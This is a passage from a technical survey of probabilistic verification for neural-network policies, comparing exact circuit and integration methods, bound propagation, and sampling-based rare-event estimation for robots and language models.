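| inactive | inactive | no | x + y ≤ 0.5 | 0.125 |
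| active | inactive | no | 0.5 < x + y ≤ 1 | 0.375 |
| active | active | no | 1 < x + y ≤ 1.5 | 0.375 |
| active | active | yes | x + y > 1.5 | 0.125 |

The last row is the exact violation probability. With density 4xy instead of 1, which makes high readings more likely, the integral over the same triangle is 11/32, or about 0.344.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, propose weighted model integration (WMI) as a common language for verification. Its formulas can describe neural networks, decision trees and random forests, and the environment model can be learned from data. This makes WMI the closest counterpart of exact compilation for real-valued inputs. Most exact WMI solvers need piecewise polynomial densities, so a Gaussian has to be approximated first.

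One example used a small network trained to predict whether someone's income exceeds a threshold from their working hours, experience and hourly wage. A single formula contained two copies of the network, to compare pairs of people who differ only in hourly wage. The network was about 90 per cent accurate, but in about 20 per cent of the input space it violated the rule that a higher wage never lowers the predicted income class. When the training data contained lower wages for women, the network favoured men, although sex was not one of its inputs.

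The method scales poorly for two reasons. The number of regions can double with every neuron, and just listing them is as hard as model counting. Integrating over each region also gets harder with more inputs, since computing the volume of a flat-sided region in many dimensions is NP-hard. To reduce the second problem, Morettin and colleagues used only three inputs in their experiments, with a network of three layers of 32 neurons. They asked how likely a prediction was to change within a small region around a test point. Using bound propagation first to find neurons that cannot change sign cut the average time from 276 to 71 seconds for regions that extended 0.1 in each direction. For regions twice as wide, the hardest cases took about 84 minutes on average. Solving parts of the problem in a well-chosen order and stopping once the total passed the limit reduced this to 46 minutes.

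### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

A program can also use slanted regions without listing all of them. Over the robot's whole square, v ≤ 0.25(x + y) + 0.5, so the speed is safe whenever x + y ≤ 1, which covers half of the square. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron, the lower bound is v ≥ 0.75(x + y) − 0.5, so the speed is unsafe whenever x + y > 5/3. The violation probability therefore lies between 0.056 and 0.5 before the program makes any cuts. Preimage approximation encloses the inputs that lead to a given output in this way, and Morettin and colleagues consider it a promising route to larger problems. The version they cite works only with uniform inputs, and its lower bounds on the probability are guaranteed.

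In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) combine such bounds with cuts between a neuron's active and inactive states. For the robot, cutting on both neurons makes the network linear in every part and gives exactly 0.125, a result that no number of boxes could give. They prove that for ReLU networks in general, the process ends after finitely many cuts because the network has finitely many neurons.

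The proof assumes the program can compute the probability of each slanted region. With many inputs, this takes too long even for Gaussian distributions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by random sampling. Their reported results therefore hold with high confidence, above 99.99 per cent in nearly all cases, whereas PV's results are certain.

They compared the two methods on problems from a 2025 verification competition. In each problem, Gaussian noise is added to an input that the network classifies correctly, and the program has two minutes to determine whether the probability that the network still behaves as required is at least 0.95. The table shows the share of problems each method solved, with results for the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

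| Problems | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV was much better on ACAS Xu, but BaB-prob solved more of the problems in every group with 30 or more inputs. On control tasks with two to five inputs, BaB-prob solved all the problems and PV solved 92 per cent, so the number of inputs does not always predict which method is better. Problems get harder for BaB-prob mainly as the number of neurons that the noise can switch on or off grows. On networks for handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer, it solved every problem when the network had two hidden layers but only 57 per cent when it had ten.

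### Ranges estimated from samples

Bounds on the output are loose mainly because the ranges for the hidden neurons are loose. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs and two layers of two neurons. Interval propagation puts the output between −56 and 32, while the true range is −33 to about 18.9. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs, takes the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron as that neuron's range, and then computes linear bounds as usual.

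The guarantee starts from a classical result that, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 0.1 per cent of a distribution lies below the smallest of 4,603 values drawn from it at random. This holds for any distribution, and the required sample size does not grow with the number of inputs. But the result limits only how often a value falls outside the sampled range, not how far. Marzari and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, to bound the distance as well.

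PT-LiRPA proved robustness against disturbances up to 3.3 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method could handle, and up to 2.3 times as large as another, with at least 99 per cent confidence. It also answered some competition problems that exact verifiers had failed to solve. Its answers are yes or no with a stated confidence, and do not give the probability of a violation.

Sampled ranges suit random disturbances better than deliberate ones. If a neuron adds up 784 independent inputs between 0 and 1, its sum can be anything from 0 to 784, but in a few thousand random trials it would stay between roughly 360 and 420. That range is right for almost every random set of inputs, but an attacker who sets every input to 1 would raise the sum to 784, far outside it.

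### Distributions known only within limits

The probabilities above assume that the input distribution is known. A probability box, or p-box, relaxes this assumption by allowing any distribution whose cumulative distribution function lies between two given curves. This function gives the probability that a quantity is at most a given value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) builds on an earlier method that propagates p-boxes through ReLU networks. The earlier method gives guaranteed but conservative bounds on the probability that a property holds.

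In the robot example, suppose each sensor may add an unknown constant error of up to 0.05 in either direction to an otherwise uniform reading. The sum of the readings can then shift by up to 0.1, so the violation probability may be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.18. For perfectly known inputs, two rounds of halving the boxes gave bounds of 0.0625 and 0.1875. A third round would tighten these to 0.094 and 0.156, a narrower range than the one due to sensor error.

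## When is sampling enough?

How much work it takes to compile a circuit or tighten a pair of bounds depends on the policy's structure and inputs. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this dependence. A tester runs the policy many times, in a simulator or in the real world, and counts the violations. If k of n independent runs break the safety property, k/n is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability. Hashing-based counters and CountingProVe are also randomised, but they need the network's weights, whereas Monte Carlo needs only its behaviour. When applied to whole runs of a system, the method is called statistical model checking. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that this method avoids the explosion in the number of states and does not require the system to be a Markov chain.

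### How many runs it takes

If the violation probability is p, an estimate from n trials has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the original robot, p = 0.098, so a thousand trials give a standard deviation of 0.009.

The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the number of violations k and the number of trials, contains the true violation probability in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Its lower end is the violation probability at which k or more violations would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would. For 98 violations in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 0.080 to 0.118.

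If a test produces no violations, the arithmetic is simpler. A policy with violation probability p gets through n independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. (The two-sided interval allows only 2.5 per cent for this error, so it ends at about 3.7/n.)

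| Violation rate to rule out | Runs without a violation | Time at 1,000 runs a second | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 seconds | 21 days |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 50 minutes | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 35 days | 5,700 years |

A policy needs to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If the limit is one in a million and the true rate is half that, the policy completes three million runs without a violation only 22 per cent of the time. Even a policy ten times safer than the limit fails about one test in four. A test designed to allow one violation needs about 4.7 million runs.

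Measuring a rate takes more violations than ruling one out. The robot that needs two of its three sensors, each with a reliability of 0.99, misses an obstacle with probability 0.000298. For the estimate to be within 10 per cent of this value with 95 per cent confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must equal a tenth of p, so

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p) ≈ 384/p ≈ 1.3 million.

However rare the violation is, the tester needs enough runs to expect about 384 of them.

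Neither formula depends on the size of the network. A larger network makes each run slower, but a tester needs the same three million runs for a policy with four tests as for a language model with billions of parameters.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing situations from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which violations are more common. If situation x has probability p(x) in the environment model and q(x) under the proposal, each violation counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average of these weights over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a violation, provided that the proposal can produce every violation that the environment model can.

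For the robot with three sensors, a tester could let each sensor fail half the time. Half of the runs would then be violations. A run in which exactly two sensors fail has weight 0.01² × 0.99 / 0.125 = 0.000792, and one in which all three fail has weight 0.000008. The expected average is ⅜ × 0.000792 + ⅛ × 0.000008 = 0.000298, the true probability of a violation. About 630 runs give the precision that previously took 1.3 million.

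Suppose the robot also has the power fault described earlier, which disables all three sensors with probability 0.001 and raises the true risk to 0.0013. A tester who doesn't know about the fault makes sensor failures more common but doesn't change how often the fault occurs. In about 92 of 100 such experiments, the estimate would be roughly 0.0003 or 0.0004, with a small apparent error. In the other eight, the fault would occur in at least one run where every sensor was otherwise working. Such a run has a weight of 7.8, which raises the estimate to about 0.013, ten times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost every experiment gives one that is badly wrong.

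Methods that adjust the proposal automatically can make the same mistake. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with two inputs and three separate failure regions. As failures become rarer, these methods easily miss the third region and give a biased estimate of the failure probability.

Learned robot policies are a natural application because good ones rarely fail in ordinary tests. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which terrain would cause a simulated four-legged robot to fail. They then tested the robot on such terrain more often and weighted the results to correct for this. From 119,990 weighted runs, they estimated a failure rate of 0.000358. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in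 the same number of runs, and would have taken about 280,000 runs to produce 100. After further training, the rate fell to 0.000147.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. Its 50 weighted trials gave a failure rate of 11.2 per cent, with an interval from 6.2 to 16.7 per cent. The weights were so uneven that the trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers mix some uniform sampling into their proposals so that no situation is ruled out. But they used the same prediction network to choose the training situations, to decide when a specialist policy should take over, and to choose the test situations. A kind of failure that this network rates as harmless would therefore be rare in both training and testing.

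### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and breaks a rare event into more common steps. If the events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ each contain the next, and Fₘ is the violation, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Suppose the original robot collides only after missing an obstacle on four readings in a row, which has probability 0.098⁴, or about 0.00009. A tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 98 miss the obstacle on the first reading. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, continues each copy independently, and repeats the process for the remaining readings. The tester then multiplies the shares of runs that missed at each of the four readings to estimate the collision probability. Getting within 10 per cent of the true value takes about 57,000 simulated readings, compared with about four million runs for ordinary sampling.

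The tester has to know what progress towards a failure looks like. If a collision can also happen because the brakes fail just after the robot detects the obstacle, this method discards those runs at the first stage, and the estimate omits all collisions of that kind. Even with a valid sequence of events, a poor measure of progress can leave hardly any runs on the way to a failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are placed. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* addresses failures caused by unlikely timing, for which earlier automatic ways of choosing levels did not work.

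In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a prompt leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Their prompts were 40 tokens long, and a program generated them from random numbers using a small language model. They first tried 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. They then made small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts, accepting a change only if the response stayed above the current length threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again.

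For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and ordinary sampling would have found about one response that long in the same number.

In four comparisons on open models, the average of five splitting runs fell within the Clopper–Pearson interval from ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. Their derivation also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, whereas the responses of the commercial models in the study varied randomly. The choice of prompts matters even more. When they used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimate for one open model fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. None of these figures is an estimate of how often ordinary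 users would get such a response.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises its past observations, so the same observation can lead to different actions. If a tester chooses hidden states at random, many of them could never arise from any real history. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe, which tries to exclude these states.

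During training, the tool records which hidden states occur in each state of the environment. It trains a classifier on these records to predict whether a hidden state is reachable. To check a safety property in a given situation, the tool draws random hidden states, keeps those classified as reachable, and runs the policy on each. The estimate is the share of these hidden states that lead to an unsafe action.

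The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An average of N independent results between 0 and 1 is within ε of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The total margin is the sum of the classifier's observed error rate, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error of the violation estimate. For example, if the observed error rate is 1 per cent and the other two terms are 2 per cent each, the margin is 5 percentage points. At 99.9 per cent confidence, this margin requires about 10,400 samples to validate the classifier and as many again to test the policy.

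Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies for each of five tasks. In three of the tasks, an agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles. In the other two, a pair of agents must push a box together, and the figure is for the worse agent. The table shows results from a million candidate hidden states, with 99 per cent confidence. The comparison method combines bound propagation with an exact calculation of the unsafe share.

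| Task | Size of hidden state | RNN-ProVe | Comparison method | No reachability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 by 4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 1.43% (216 s) | 23.87% |
| Grid, 8 by 8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% |
| Grid, 16 by 16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | over 45 min | 4.94% |
| Box, 10 by 10 | 16 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | – | – |
| Box, 20 by 20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | – | – |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case, not counting the training of the classifier. On the two smaller grids, its estimates are close to those of the much slower method. The last column shows how misleading unreachable hidden states can be. In the other three tasks, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with no violations.

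The guarantee also depends heavily on the classifier, which had an error rate of 1.64 per cent on the largest grid and accepted about one candidate in eight. If it wrongly accepted 1.64 per cent of all candidates, these would make up about 13 per cent of the hidden states in the test, far more than the stated margin allows for. The estimate also gives equal weight to every accepted hidden state, although the policy may reach some of them much more often than others, so it is closer to a violation rate across states than to the probability of a violation in use.

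Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare violations. Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.6 trillion samples to estimate the probability of a violation to within one in a million at 99 per cent confidence. If no violations occur in testing, 4.6 million runs are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the probability is below one in a million.

### Rare outputs of language models

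No existing compiler comes close to handling a modern language model, so work on its rarest outputs relies on sampling or on approximations of the model's internal behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next one when prompts are drawn at random from a given distribution. They used models with one, two and four layers and chose tokens for which this probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model and computed the reference values from about 4.3 billion runs.

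Their importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token. Activation extrapolation, their other approach, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and extends it to cases outside the sample. The best version splits the internal numbers from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling generally did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling is likely to fail if the search finds no prompt that triggers the token, and Wu and Hilton introduced extrapolation in the hope of handling such cases. They are still interested in extrapolation because it offers new ways to make rare outputs less likely, whereas importance sampling essentially leads back to adversarial training,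 in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the same models, working with the internal numbers instead of the prompts. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, and the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. Parulekar and Liu state that their figures are not certified bounds, since splitting draws from a fitted distribution that may not match the real one. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four cases, so the relative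 standard error is 48 per cent.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to compare models that answer more than 99.9 per cent of benchmark questions correctly. It achieves a relative standard error of about 1 per cent for error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 39 million questions to match that precision for one of the models, which had an error rate of 0.0254 per cent.

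Other studies fix the prompt and treat the response as random, as Nazeri and colleagues do. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) sample responses from an altered copy of the model, called the proposal, and weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation needed to construct the proposal.

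The estimates are still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. Yang and colleagues also describe how a proposal can miss a failure mode. An altered model may learn to produce one kind of bad response often while hardly ever producing another that is just as likely in the original model. The sample then contains many failures, but the estimate is too low unless one of the neglected responses appears, in which case its huge weight makes the estimate far too high.

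*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a separate proposal distribution. The method pauses the model partway through writing many responses, groups similar partial responses, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same, which makes the estimate right on average however the responses are grouped.

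One test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Ordinary sampling had found about 13 toxic continuations of one opening in 1,048,576 attempts, a rate of 0.0000124. The new method, using 14,336 samples per run and groups based on the model's internal numbers, estimated the rate at 0.0000129 on average over 40 runs. But individual runs varied by more than the estimate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When the team formed the groups at random, 91 per cent of runs returned zero.

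The samples remain useful if the definition of a violation changes. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counts as a violation and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the new method's estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent. Two methods whose proposals targeted the most toxic stories were off by about 60 per cent, because they had produced too few milder ones.

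### Sampling or a circuit

Sampling can test any policy that a simulator can run, including one that uses camera images, has memory, or can be reached only through a company's interface. Tests of the physical system don't need an environment model. In fog, a thousand real encounters with an obstacle would produce about 200 misses, which would show that the robot's computed risk of 0.098 was wrong. Neither the circuit alone nor a simulator that treats the sensors as independent could reveal this error. If the acceptable risk is one in a hundred and the policy is much safer than that, a few hundred runs may be enough, and compiling the policy would then be unnecessary.

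Circuits are more practical than ordinary sampling when the probabilities are tiny. If the robot's three sensors each fail with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the violation probability falls to about 0.00000003. The circuit computes this with the same few additions and multiplications, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 13 billion runs to estimate it to within 10 per cent. Importance sampling would need only about 640, but the tester would have to already know that sensor failures cause the violations. A compiler finds every combination that breaks the rule, as long as the formula describes the causes.

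Conditional questions are also easier to answer with a circuit. At the original failure rate of 0.01, all three sensors have failed in 0.34 per cent of violations. A circuit gives this figure directly, while 1.3 million ordinary runs would contain only one or two such cases. An inspector can also recheck a certified circuit without trusting the compiler. The inspector can replay recorded test runs too, but the record doesn't prove that the tester drew them at random or reported all of them.

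These advantages have had little effect on the tools available for learned policies. Marzari and colleagues list no tool based on compiled circuits in the main table of their July 2026 survey. Most of the non-probabilistic methods in the table use bound propagation or related ways of enclosing a network's outputs. Others use logical or integer-programming solvers, safety functions from control theory, or exact lists of the unsafe input regions. The probabilistic entries include tools that combine such bounds with sampling, monitors that run alongside the policy, and methods based on temporal logic. Only three entries deal with more than one step.

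The survey's comparison shows why users might accept an approximate answer. For one aircraft collision-avoidance policy, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs. A method with guaranteed bounds covered 90.8 per cent of them in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method covered 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs among the open problems, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly exaggerate them.
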